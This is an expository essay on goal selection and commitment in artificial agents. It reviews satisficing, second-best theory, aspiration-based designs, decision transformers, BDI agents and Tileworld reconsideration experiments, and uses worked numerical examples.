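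With enough information, an agent can calculate the threshold. Suppose the net benefit of each new option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each look costs s, and the agent can look as often as it likes. If its best option so far has a net benefit of a, the next one is better with probability (100 − a)/100, and when it is better, the improvement averages (100 − a)/2. The expected improvement from one more look is therefore (100 − a)²/200. The agent should stop when this falls to s, which happens at

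a = 100 − √(200s)

If each look costs 2, the threshold is 80. On average, the agent then needs five looks and ends up with an option worth 90, or 80 after subtracting the cost of the search. If each look costs 8, the threshold drops to 60.

Simon argued that people seldom have this information. They set the threshold by experience, raising it when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they aren't. Such a threshold will often be wrong, but some errors are worse than others. If each look reduces the payoff by 2, an agent with a threshold of 50 ends up with 71 on average, only 9 less than the best possible. With a threshold of 95, it needs 20 looks on average and ends up with just 57.5. In this example, an agent loses more than twice as much by setting the threshold 15 too high as by setting it 30 too low.

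### The second best

When the ideal state is out of reach, the state most like it may not be the best alternative. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained why in 1956. According to their theory of the second best, if one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer best. A standard example is a monopoly whose factories pollute. Competition is normally an improvement, but if nobody can control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase output and pollution, and do more harm than good.

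The truck example also shows this. Suppose the ideal is to have the truck fuelled and loaded with frozen food by 7 a.m., and the fuel pump breaks. The available state most like the ideal is a loaded truck with an empty tank. But the food will thaw in a truck that can't leave, so it is better to keep the food in the freezer, even though that achieves neither part of the goal.

Loading the truck isn't a goal in its own right in Wellman and Doyle's terms, because whether the agent prefers it depends on the fuel. They give the example of a person who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. They warn that a planner that splits a combined goal into parts may pursue parts that are bad in themselves. An agent that settles for partial success should therefore score the resulting state as a whole. With Keyder and Geffner's translation, for example, a designer could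 penalize the combination of a loaded truck and an empty tank.

### Choosing goals while the agent is running

In *Autonomous Goal Selection Operation for Agent Based Architectures*, Kondrakunta and Cox tested whether an agent does better by weighing benefits and costs than by taking goals in the order they arrive. In each problem, the agent was given one to seven towers to build before a deadline, each one to seven blocks high. A finished tower scored one point per block, and an unfinished one scored nothing. Taller towers took disproportionately longer, with estimated times of 1 for one block, 5.4 for four and 22.4 for seven. The agent that weighed benefits and costs chose the combination of towers with the highest total score that fitted the deadline, then built them in order of score per unit of time.

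In one problem, the towers had heights of 4, 2, 5 and 3, in that order, and the deadline was 10. The baseline agent built the first two and scored 6. The selecting agent scored 7 because it compared combinations of towers and chose those of heights 4 and 3, which together take 8.8. An agent that took the towers with the best ratios would have built those of heights 2 and 3, run out of time for another, and scored only 5.

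When the estimates were exact, the baseline never did better than the selecting agent on any plotted result. Kondrakunta and Cox then varied the actual scores, times and deadlines at random around their expected values. Each condition covered 30 problems, and the results are approximate shares of the total possible score:

| Variation in scores and times | Variation in deadline of 10 | Selecting agent | Oldest goal first |
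|---|---|---|---|
| ±20% | None | 60% | 50% |
| ±50% | None | Just over 45% | 40% |
| ±20% | ±50% | 55% | Just under 45% |
| ±50% | ±50% | Just over 50% | Just over 40% |

The baseline occasionally won in every condition except the first. In one case, the towers had heights of 4, 1 and 2, and building all three was expected to take 8.6. The selecting agent built the two short ones first, then construction ran late and it couldn't finish the tall one. The baseline started with the tall tower and scored about 5.5, compared with the selecting agent's 3.3. Ordering goals by their ratios had left the most valuable one until last, when it was most exposed to delays.

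These results suggest that even rough estimates of value and cost are useful. But the baseline used neither, so the experiment can't show whether this is the best way to use them.

Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022), in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*, added unexpected events. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to search 25 areas for concentrations of fish within 600 units of time, while remoras attached to it and barriers blocked its way. In the other, an arsonist and a thief disrupted the building of towers. The agent had to decide whether to deal with each problem or carry on with its main goals. It judged the threat to its goals from records of similar past problems. It used thresholds set by an expert to decide whether the harm to its own condition, or the chance of the problem recurring, was high. It also estimated how many of its goals it had the resources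 to achieve.

The researchers compared this agent with one that ignored unexpected events, one that chose its response at random, and one that worked in a world without such events. They ran 300 trials of the underwater task and 2,000 trials of the building task for each agent. In both tasks, the agent that ignored events achieved the fewest of its main goals, and the random one achieved the second fewest. The agent that assessed each problem gradually caught up with the one that faced no disruption. None of the four calculated the net benefit of responding to an event, so it isn't clear whether that would have worked better.

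### Whether any plan is the best one

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that agents can't choose plans by looking for the one with the highest expected value. His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 has the higher expected value. The robot could also deliver it to office 2 and then recharge its battery, which may well be better than only delivering it to office 1. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging would be better still. Since the robot can almost always improve a plan by adding another useful errand, a rule of adopting only the best plan would reject them all.

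A plan for the rest of the agent's existence would avoid this problem, because nobody could extend it, but no real agent could construct one. Pollock calculates that an agent considering only 300 yes-or-no facts would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations.

Defenders of net-benefit planning can reply that the planner scores every plan against the same list of goals. If recharging is on the list, the planner considers adding it to either delivery, and the plan for office 1 scores higher. If recharging isn't on the list, adding it brings no benefit and lowers the plan's score. The list is finite, so the agent can't keep improving a plan forever by adding errands.

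Pollock accepts that optimal plans can exist in closed problems like this, but thinks that an agent exploring a planet, say, doesn't face one. He also points out that the best plan for a longer list of goals may not contain the best plan for a shorter one. For example, if only the upper spring is on the surveyor's list, the surveyor should stay at home, but adding the lower one makes both worth visiting. How well the reply works therefore depends on how well the list is drawn up.

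Pollock's alternative also relies on expected values. The agent combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan, and it prefers master plans with higher expected values. A new plan is worth adopting if it improves the master plan. For a surveyor who is already going to the valley on other business, visiting the lower spring gains 40 and loses 10, so it improves the master plan by 30. For a surveyor who isn't already going, the visit makes the master plan worse by 20.

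This is a net-benefit calculation that takes the agent's other commitments into account, and it doesn't require a complete list of goals. But it can miss combinations. If a surveyor has no other business in the valley and considers the springs one at a time, they will reject the upper one at −15 and the lower one at −20. Visiting both would improve the master plan by 15, but the surveyor will discover this only by evaluating the two visits together.

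## The view that goals are targets to aim at, not outcomes to score

To rank goals by net benefit, an agent needs a value for every outcome it might reach, including failures. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* proposes instead that a goal is a model of how the agent wants the world to be, much like its model of how the world is. Such a goal gives the agent something to move towards but need not include a score for each outcome that falls short.

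### Goal-models

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow". They assign a number to every possible state of the world, so they usually depend on simple features that every state has, such as how well off people are. Goal-models are "local but deep". Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may have no idea how to score a cathedral that falls short of it, or what chance of one design they would trade for a given chance of another. Ngo thinks great architects work by moving in whichever direction brings them closer to a single ideal, rather than by making such comparisons.

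Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and correcting its path, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on one side or the other. Ngo relates this to Abram Demski's distinction between optimising by selection, which means picking the best of several options, and optimising by control, which means steering a single process as it unfolds.

Ngo concedes that steering makes the most sense close to the target. A chief executive can steer a company by keeping it growing steadily, but a high school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer toward it. The student first has to choose between plans based on how likely each is to succeed. The rocket also needs a target before it can aim. Goal-models are therefore better at explaining how an agent pursues a goal than how it should choose one.

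Ngo suggests that people choose goals and plans that fit their identities, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", so choosing is itself a way of steering. This may describe people well, but it is risky as advice because, as Ngo mentions, people also protect their identities by ignoring evidence against them. A student who did that would miss signs that a plan was failing.

### Aiming at an attainable level

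Aspiration-based designs are algorithms for pursuing a target. The user specifies a level of some quantity, and the agent tries to achieve that level on average rather than exceed it. *Aspiration-Based Designs 2. Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* describes a household robot that buys apples. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve, so when it has x left, it asks for 21 + (5 − x). A satisficer told to get at least that many could still buy as many as possible.

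"Feasible" here means that the target lies between the lowest and highest averages that any policy could achieve. In a simplified version of the trip, the robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Working backwards, the robot finds the range of averages open to it after each action. If the target is 2.5 apples, it then gives each action its own target, as close to 2.5 as the range allows:

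| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rest of the algorithm has three steps:

1. The robot picks one action whose target is at most 2.5 and one whose target is at least 2.5. It may do this in any way it likes.
2. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If it picked staying and walking, it walks with probability 5/6. If it picked staying and the bus, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus's target is already 2.5.
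3. It acts, sees where it ends up, and sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range. The bus's target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. A robot that reaches the market therefore aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, and one that arrives too late aims for 0.

It then repeats the procedure. At the market, it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise, for an average of 3.75. It reaches the market two times in three, so the overall average is 2.5.

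The algorithm always meets a feasible target on average, provided that the robot's model is correct and the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. The random choice preserves the average because the robot picks the probabilities to do so, and resetting the target preserves it because the new target keeps the same relative position in the range.

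An agent can meet a target on average and still miss it every time. The robot that takes the bus comes home with no apples a third of the time, three apples half the time and six apples a sixth of the time. This hardly matters for a weekly errand, where the errors roughly cancel out. But as *Aspiration-Based Designs* points out, an agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could hit the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm is designed to avoid this by favouring intermediate actions.

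*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a set of acceptable averages, such as any combination of ten apples and oranges that costs at most €1 per fruit, or a set of acceptable probabilities, such as at least a 90% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of damage. For each action it considers, the agent shifts the set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits what that action can achieve. It then randomises between actions so that the overall average stays within the original set.

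There are usually many policies that meet such a target, so the agent can choose between them by other criteria, such as avoiding side effects or keeping outcomes predictable. This is the main attraction for Dima and colleagues, who worry that an AI system told to maximise a badly specified score will take extreme actions to raise it.

If the rover's operators ask for an average value of at least 70 at an average cost of at most 20, the rover will nearly always go to the gravel bed. A target of 90 would be infeasible, because the best average available is 80. A target of at least 79 at a cost of at most 60 is also feasible, but it would usually send the rover to the outcrop. Dima and colleagues acknowledge that this method builds any trade-offs into the target set. Whoever sets the target still has to decide how much cost a given value justifies.

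### Goals as ways of grouping experience

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that choosing goals by their value is circular. If an agent's goals determine what it values, the agent can't use those values to select its goals. They propose judging a goal by how it leads the agent to divide up its experience.

Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all routes there as the same. If they also want a coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues call each group of equivalent routes a telic state, from the Greek *telos* ("end" or "purpose").

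Formally, an experience h is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal g is a preference order over probability distributions of experiences. Two distributions A and B are equivalent, written A ~ B, if each is at least as good as the other. A telic state is a class of equivalent distributions. In a given environment, each policy π produces a distribution Pπ, so each policy also belongs to a telic state. In practice, the agent ignores differences in the probability of a desired outcome up to a threshold ε.

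Choosing a goal then becomes a trade-off between how finely the goal divides experience into groups and how complex a policy the agent needs to reach each one. Amir and colleagues give the example of a chess opening. Players can usually plan only a few moves ahead, so the goal of checkmate doesn't help them tell a good first move from a bad one. Developing their pieces and controlling the centre are more useful goals.

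A goal's telic states are *telic-controllable* if the agent can reach every one of them from its default policy π₀ in a finite number of limited changes. Each change must satisfy

D(Pπₜ₊₁ ‖ Pπₜ) ≤ δ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and δ is the most the agent can manage in one change. If a telic state is out of reach, an algorithm adds an intermediate one, as far towards it as δ allows. The agent can move to the intermediate state and continue from there.

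Amir and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line, starting from 0. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 (the good region) and avoid finishing between −3 and −1 (the bad region). Its policy consists of the mean and standard deviation of its steps, which are 0 and 1 by default, so at first it is equally likely to finish in either region. There are three telic states, depending on whether the probability of finishing in the good region is at least 0.1 higher than that of finishing in the bad region, at least 0.1 lower, or neither. With δ set to one bit per step, the agent can reach all three. Amir and colleagues report that moving the centre of the good region from 2 to 2.5 puts it out of reach, and that adding an intermediate telic state makes it reachable again.

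The printed settings don't support this result. An agent with a mean step of 1/12 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would finish in the shifted region about 28% of the time and in the bad region about 8% of the time. Changing to that policy takes only about 0.46 bits per step, well within the limit. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) gives an intermediate policy with a mean step of 1.37, which would take the agent to around 41. The example explains the method but isn't evidence that it works.

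Controllability also can't be the only criterion. An agent with no preferences has only one telic state, which it is already in, so its representation is trivially controllable. In the 2024 paper, Amir and colleagues recommend goals with controllable telic states only if all else is equal. The rover's ridge would fail the test because no change of policy gets the rover there. But the test gives no reason to prefer the gravel bed to the outcrop if the rover can easily plan a route to either.

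### A sure 95 or a long shot at 100

Suppose an agent can choose between an action that always yields 95 and a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The agent wants 100, and its records show that only the gamble has ever yielded 100, so it gambles. It gets 1 on average when it could have had 95. More data wouldn't help, because every new 100 in the records would also come from a gamble.

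Following Ngo's advice to the student also leads to the gamble if only 100 counts as success, because the gamble has a 1% chance of reaching 100 and the sure action has none. A goal-model can avoid this choice, since Ngo says it makes sense to talk about an agent's distance from its goal, and 95 is close to 100. But the agent then has to weigh a certain miss of 5 against a 99% chance of a miss of 100, which amounts to scoring the misses.

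An aspiration-based agent avoids the mistake. It would calculate that it can achieve averages from 1 to 95, so it would recognise 100 as infeasible, and if asked for 95 it would take the sure action. An agent therefore goes wrong when its target is a single outcome that depends partly on luck and it assumes that whatever preceded that outcome is a good way to get it, not simply because it has a target.

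AI researchers ran into this problem with decision transformers, which learn from records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the total reward that the user wants. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this can fail, using an example with three actions that appear equally often in the records. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third also has a negative average and never gives exactly 1. Of the records that end with a reward of 1, two thirds therefore come from the first action and one third from the second. An agent asked for a reward of 1 chooses the actions in those proportions, so it gets (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

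They also proved that, with unlimited data, an agent trained this way can achieve a goal consistently if and only if knowing that past attempts achieved it gives no information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. This condition always holds in a deterministic environment, where repeating the actions repeats the result. It fails for the gamble, because an attempt that ended with 100 must be one in which the gamble paid off.

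Learning with telic states can involve a similar confusion. In Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), *States as goal-directed concepts*, the agent moves its policy towards the nearest distribution of experiences with the property it wants. Suppose one lever wins 80% of the time and another 20%, and an agent that pulls each equally often wants to win 80% of the time. In the nearest such distribution, it pulls the better lever only 68% of the time, and both levers win more often than they really do. An agent that copied those choices would win only about 61% of the time after one update, though it could keep improving by repeating the update.

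### What later work repaired

Paster and colleagues also proposed a fix called ESPER. It groups past attempts by something that doesn't depend on luck, such as the actions taken. It then labels each attempt with its group's average reward and trains the agent to aim for a requested average. In the choice between 95 and 100, ESPER would ideally label every gamble with 1 and every sure action with 95, so an agent asked for 95 would take the sure action.

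They compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with CQL, a method that learns the value of actions directly. A score of 1 is the best possible average:

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER's success is some evidence against the view that goals are targets to aim at rather than outcomes to score. The method works by replacing the outcome the user wants with an average over good and bad luck, which is close to an expected value.

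Later work has clarified what an agent gains by copying its successes. *Learning from Failures* (2026) gives a formula for the new policy:

new probability of an action = old probability × (chance of success after the action ÷ overall chance of success)

When an agent learns by copying its successes, how often it chose each action before strongly affects how often it chooses it afterward. Suppose it takes one action 99% of the time, with a 50% chance of success, and another 1% of the time, with a 90% chance. After copying its successes, it still takes the better action only about 1.8% of the time.

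*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that an agent can't lower its success rate by copying its successes exactly, but the gain may be tiny. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the agent starts by taking each equally often, its success rate rises from 0.5 to only 0.50005. The agent would need about 230 rounds of copying to take the better action 99% of the time. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) studies this repeated process.

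Russo's guarantee doesn't protect an agent that has defined success badly. Suppose it starts out taking the sure 95 and the gamble equally often, and counts only 100 as success. Copying its successes doubles its success rate from 0.5% to 1%, as the theorem allows, but lowers its average payoff from 48 to 1. If it counted 95 or more as success, copying would lead it to take the sure action about 99% of the time and average about 94. Russo warns that raising the threshold for success can speed up improvement but lead the agent away from what its designer wants.

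### Whether rich goals can be scored

Defenders can reply that the choice between 95 and 100 is unfair because it comes with scores, which nobody has for cathedrals. Dima and colleagues argue that many human goals concern several aspects of the world, with no obvious way to combine them into one score. Amir and colleagues add that explaining musicians or basketball players as maximisers of a reward may miss what makes the activity worthwhile to them, such as how one player's movements fit with another's.

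A commenter on *On Goal-Models* argues that having a model as a goal helps if an agent discovers that something central to its goals doesn't exist. A model that includes how the parts relate and why they matter gives the agent a basis for repairing the goal, which a bare list of scores for states does not.

The same commenter thinks an agent can sometimes derive a preference order from a goal-model, at least for situations where it has to act. This would answer much of the objection, because an architect with two affordable designs only has to compare those two, not every possible cathedral. But the comparison has to include the ways each design could fail. If the design closer to the architect's ideal has a one in five chance of collapsing, the architect can't decide whether to build it from the ideal alone, and also has to consider how bad a collapse would be.

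## When to give up an adopted goal for a better one

An agent may find a better option after it has started on a goal. Suppose the rover has set off for the outcrop and used 10 of the 60 units the trip requires when its camera detects the gravel bed, which is worth almost as much and takes only 15 units to reach. An agent that ranks goals by net benefit would compare the two sites again and change course. But Bratman and others thought plans were meant to save an agent from having to keep deliberating, and an agent that makes such comparisons at every step loses much of that benefit.

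*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the design of a system that sequences aircraft landing at Sydney airport. The wind can change while the system is calculating a landing order or while the aircraft are flying to meet their assigned times. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after each change, but the wind may change again while it is choosing. An ordinary computer program would run to the end, even if its plan no longer worked. Rao and Georgeff instead have the system store its current plan and reconsider it only after a significant change. This assumes that the system can recognise significant changes instantly.

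### Counting only what is left to pay

Whether switching is worthwhile depends only on future costs and benefits. If the rover has already spent x units on the way to the outcrop, its options are worth

continuing: 80 − (60 − x) = 20 + x

switching: 75 − 15 = 60

After the rover has spent 10 units, continuing to the outcrop is worth 30, so it should switch to the gravel bed. After 40 units, it needs only 20 more to reach the outcrop, and both options are worth 60. Beyond that point it should continue, even though the gravel bed would have been a much better choice at the start.

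An agent can therefore rationally persist with a goal while ignoring sunk costs, which are past costs it can't recover. The 40 units matter only because they have reduced the remaining cost. If the rover then finds a rockfall that raises the remaining cost from 20 to 50, the outcrop is worth 30 and the rover should switch. Continuing just to avoid wasting the 40 units would be a mistake.

This assumes that the gravel bed still takes 15 units to reach. If the rover has been driving away from it, or has to discard preparations it made for the outcrop, switching takes more. An extra 10 units would lower the break-even point from 40 to 30.

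Deliberation also uses resources. Suppose the rover has used 20 units, so continuing is worth 40. Switching to the gravel bed would be worth 50, after subtracting the extra 10 units it requires, if the bed is as good as it looks. The rover has only glimpsed the bed and thinks there is a 30% chance of that. Otherwise the bed is worthless. A closer look would settle the question and has a 30% chance of leading to a gain of 10, so it is worth making only if it uses less than 3 units. Frequent checks also add up. If the rover used 1 unit on a check before each of the first 40 units of driving, the checks would use 40 units in total, which is the most it could have gained by switching at the start.

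### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent by what can make them give up a commitment:

- A blindly committed agent refuses any new belief or desire that is at odds with what it has committed to.
- A single-minded agent lets new beliefs, but not new desires, end a commitment.
- An open-minded agent lets either new beliefs or new desires end a commitment.

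If a rockfall makes the outcrop unreachable, a blindly committed rover keeps driving towards it, while the single-minded and open-minded rovers stop. After discovering the gravel bed, the single-minded rover still heads for the outcrop, because the outcrop is no harder to reach than before. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal works in the same way. The open-minded rover can switch if the discovery changes what it wants, but the definition doesn't specify when it should. Rao and Georgeff don't claim that any one of these strategies is right for every agent.

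Rao and Georgeff had earlier described a more flexible kind of commitment, called relativised commitment, which they found in Cohen and Levesque's work. It also lets an agent drop its goal when some specified condition holds. For example, a designer could let the rover abandon the outcrop if it finds a site whose net benefit is at least 20 higher than the outcrop's. The rover would then need a quick way to tell when that condition holds.

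### Setting a goal aside without dropping it

An agent that switches goals can still remember the old one. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010), an agent has a ranked list of goals, some of which may conflict. It works down the list and activates each goal that it can achieve together with those already active. The others stay on the list as inactive goals, and the agent repeats the process after each event.

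Their example is an agent who wants, in order of priority, to be always rich, to get a PhD and to be always happy. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with either of the others, so she pursues wealth and happiness. Then she goes bankrupt, and staying rich becomes impossible. The PhD is now her highest-priority achievable goal, so she activates it and stops pursuing happiness. If she had deleted the PhD from her list when it first conflicted with being rich, she couldn't have returned to it.

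The example also shows how weak her commitment is. She stops pursuing happiness without having achieved it, decided to drop it or found it impossible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that her active goals are less stable than intentions in Bratman's theory, and that she could be said to waste resources by optimising them at every step. They suggest a future version in which she would reconsider her goals only under specific conditions.

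Frequent reconsideration is a particular problem when goals are nearly equal. Khan and Lespérance criticise an earlier system, by Shapiro and Brewka, that allows conflicting goals to have the same priority. Because nothing determines how the agent should break the tie, an unrelated event can change which goal it pursues. Khan and Lespérance avoid this by giving every goal a different rank. But an agent that ranks goals by estimated net benefit can have a similar problem without an exact tie. If the rover's estimates for the outcrop and the gravel bed both fluctuate around 60, it could keep turning back and forth until it has made enough progress towards one that the other no longer looks better. Requiring a minimum improvement before switching would prevent this.

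### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its goals is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied in a simulation called the Tileworld. In the original version, an agent on a grid scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version, which Simari and Parsons describe in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* as having no tiles, so the agent scores by walking to a hole. The agent knows where all the holes are and plans a route to one at a time. Two important settings are dynamism, the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent, and planning cost, the number of steps the agent takes to make a plan.

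A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, a cautious agent reconsiders at every clock tick, and agents in between reconsider after a fixed number of ticks. According to the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani's summary of the results in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

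In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack, who also worked with Bratman and Israel, repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Agents had more to think about than in the simpler versions because they had to refuel, could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and earned more for using tiles that matched a hole's shape. They used filtering, which means ignoring most new options that conflict with current plans. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.

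The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest. The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, then shrank, and at the fastest setting both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. In a faster world, more options appear and the agent has less time to respond, so it gains more by not considering them all. But it also completes fewer of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more.

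These results confirm Kinny and Georgeff's finding that commitment can help, but differ from theirs in worlds that change very fast, where their cautious agents did best. A likely reason is the time deliberation takes, which a later experiment varied directly.

### Choosing when to deliberate

Bold and cautious agents both follow a fixed rule, whatever is happening around them. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide when to deliberate. They build on a proposal by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald to treat deliberation as one more action, with a value of

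V(d) = Δ(d) − TC(|d|)

Here Δ(d) is how much the agent expects deliberation d to improve its next action, and TC(|d|) is the penalty for the time it takes. The agent deliberates if the value is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan. The rover used the same reasoning when it compared an expected gain of 3 with the penalty for a closer look.

Since Δ is usually hard to calculate, Schut and Wooldridge use a rough substitute in the Tileworld. The agent keeps going if

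distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

and otherwise deliberates. The estimate covers holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the chosen hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. With one new hole, the agent continues, because 6 is less than 10. With two, the right-hand side falls to 5 and the agent stops to deliberate.

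They compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20 × 20 grid, with dynamism from 1 to 80 and planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps. Each test had 25 trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious one did better above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every level of dynamism. As planning time increased, the cautious agent's performance fell most, and the adaptive agent scored very close to the bold one while making far fewer moves.

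Pollack's committed agents may have done well even in fast-changing worlds because constant reconsideration would have taken too long. It helps an agent keep up with change only if it is quick, and her agents had several kinds of goals and plans to weigh.

The adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer, which is surprising for an agent that is supposed to take deliberation time into account. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so the agent needs to plan again sooner. But their Tileworld rule leaves out the general formula's penalty for time. An agent that subtracted this penalty might have reconsidered less often and done better when planning was slow. The experiment shows the benefit of adapting to the rate of change, which the agent was told in advance, but it is a weaker test of whether agents can account for the time deliberation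 takes.

Simari and Parsons asked how such agents compare with one that has worked out the best move for every situation beforehand. That agent would never need to commit to a hole, because its policy would already account for every alternative. Working out such a policy is difficult because there are so many situations. An n × n grid has n² positions for the agent and 2 to the power n² arrangements of holes, which makes 1,048,576 situations on a 4 × 4 grid and about 10³² on a 10 × 10 grid.

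They therefore simplified the problem, for instance by having the agent consider only the three nearest holes. On a 7 × 7 grid, the best simplified policy beat Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent, even when planning took that agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the adaptive agent did much better than the simplified policies in slowly changing worlds and never did worse. These preliminary tests, with 20 runs per setting, suggest that commitment is useful mainly because agents can't calculate everything, and that they may not need it when the problem is small enough.

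### Cariani's rule for reopening a decision

Cariani looks for a rule that would work outside the Tileworld. Someone who has booked a train and a hotel to see a Broadway musical might then learn that a favourite artist is playing near home on the same date. Cariani treats whether to reconsider the trip as a separate question from what to do afterwards. Reconsidering puts the concert back among the options, but the person may still decide to see the musical.

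The check that triggers reconsideration has to be cheaper than deliberation itself, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. It will also make mistakes, since a cheap check that always predicted the outcome would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani finds fault with four existing kinds of trigger:

- In the original Tileworld, the agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth enough more points than its current one. This fails if the agent wants to reach a certain total as soon as possible, because a small hole nearby may be all it needs.
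- An agent that reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks ignores what has changed in the meantime.
- Comparing the overall desirability of the options works for any task, but takes almost as much effort as deliberating.
- Schut and Wooldridge's kind of rule estimates the value of deliberating from a few features of the grid. Cariani doubts that these are good estimates, and sees the rule as a simple test of the surroundings more than as reasoning about reasoning.

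Cariani's alternative is to compare individual factors that make an option desirable, using only those that the agent knows at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one such factor dᵢ,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold for that factor. The agent compares an alternative only with the option it has already chosen in answer to the same question. A new hole competes with the hole the agent is heading for, for example, and not with its plan for refuelling.

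For the rover, the factors could be a site's value and the remaining drive to it, each with a threshold of 20. After 10 units of driving, the outcrop is still 50 units away and the gravel bed is 15. The difference of 35 exceeds the threshold, so the rover does the full calculation and switches. After 30 units the difference is only 15, so the rover continues to the outcrop, although switching would still bring a net gain of 10 if it had no other downsides. After 40 units the rover also continues, but loses nothing by doing so.

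The rule's weakness is that it considers one factor at a time. A site worth 15 more than the current one and costing 15 less to reach would be a gain of 30, but wouldn't trigger reconsideration. A site that costs 25 less and is worth 40 less would trigger it, even though switching would be a loss of 15. Cariani allows designers to add factors, so they could include value minus cost. For the rover this is a single subtraction, but then the check already includes most of the computation needed for deliberation. Cariani suggests that in harder problems the agent could use a rough model of its preferences for the check and save its full preferences for deliberation.

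The rule is therefore more general than its predecessors and includes the original comparison of points as a special case. But Cariani hasn't tested it in simulations, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions than Schut and Wooldridge's does.

### Why people stick with their goals

People are often reluctant to give up goals even when switching would be better. The usual explanation is sunk costs. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they continue with a project to recover what they have put into it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly's *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* reviews evidence that this can't be the whole explanation, because people become attached to goals before they have invested anything.

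In an experiment by Chu and Schulz (2022), adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Either before or after choosing, they learned what it would take to achieve each goal. When they learned this afterwards, both adults and children tended to stay with their first choice. The rover's calculation can't justify this, because they had made no progress that would leave them less to do.

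A 2024 experiment by Holton and others examined what people notice while pursuing a goal. Participants advanced step by step towards a chosen goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed independently, so they should sometimes have switched. As they progressed, they paid less and less attention to information about the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. For an agent that maximises net benefit, a drop of 10 in the value of its current goal is as good a reason to switch as a rise of 10 in the value of an alternative.

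Holton and colleagues suggest that people monitor their current goal against a stored standard, such as the progress they expected to make, instead of constantly comparing it with alternatives. Foraging animals seem to do something similar when they leave a patch whose yield has fallen below the average for the area. This takes less work than Cariani's check because the agent doesn't examine any alternatives. For the same reason, a rover that worked this way would give up on the outcrop after a rockfall but would miss the gravel bed.

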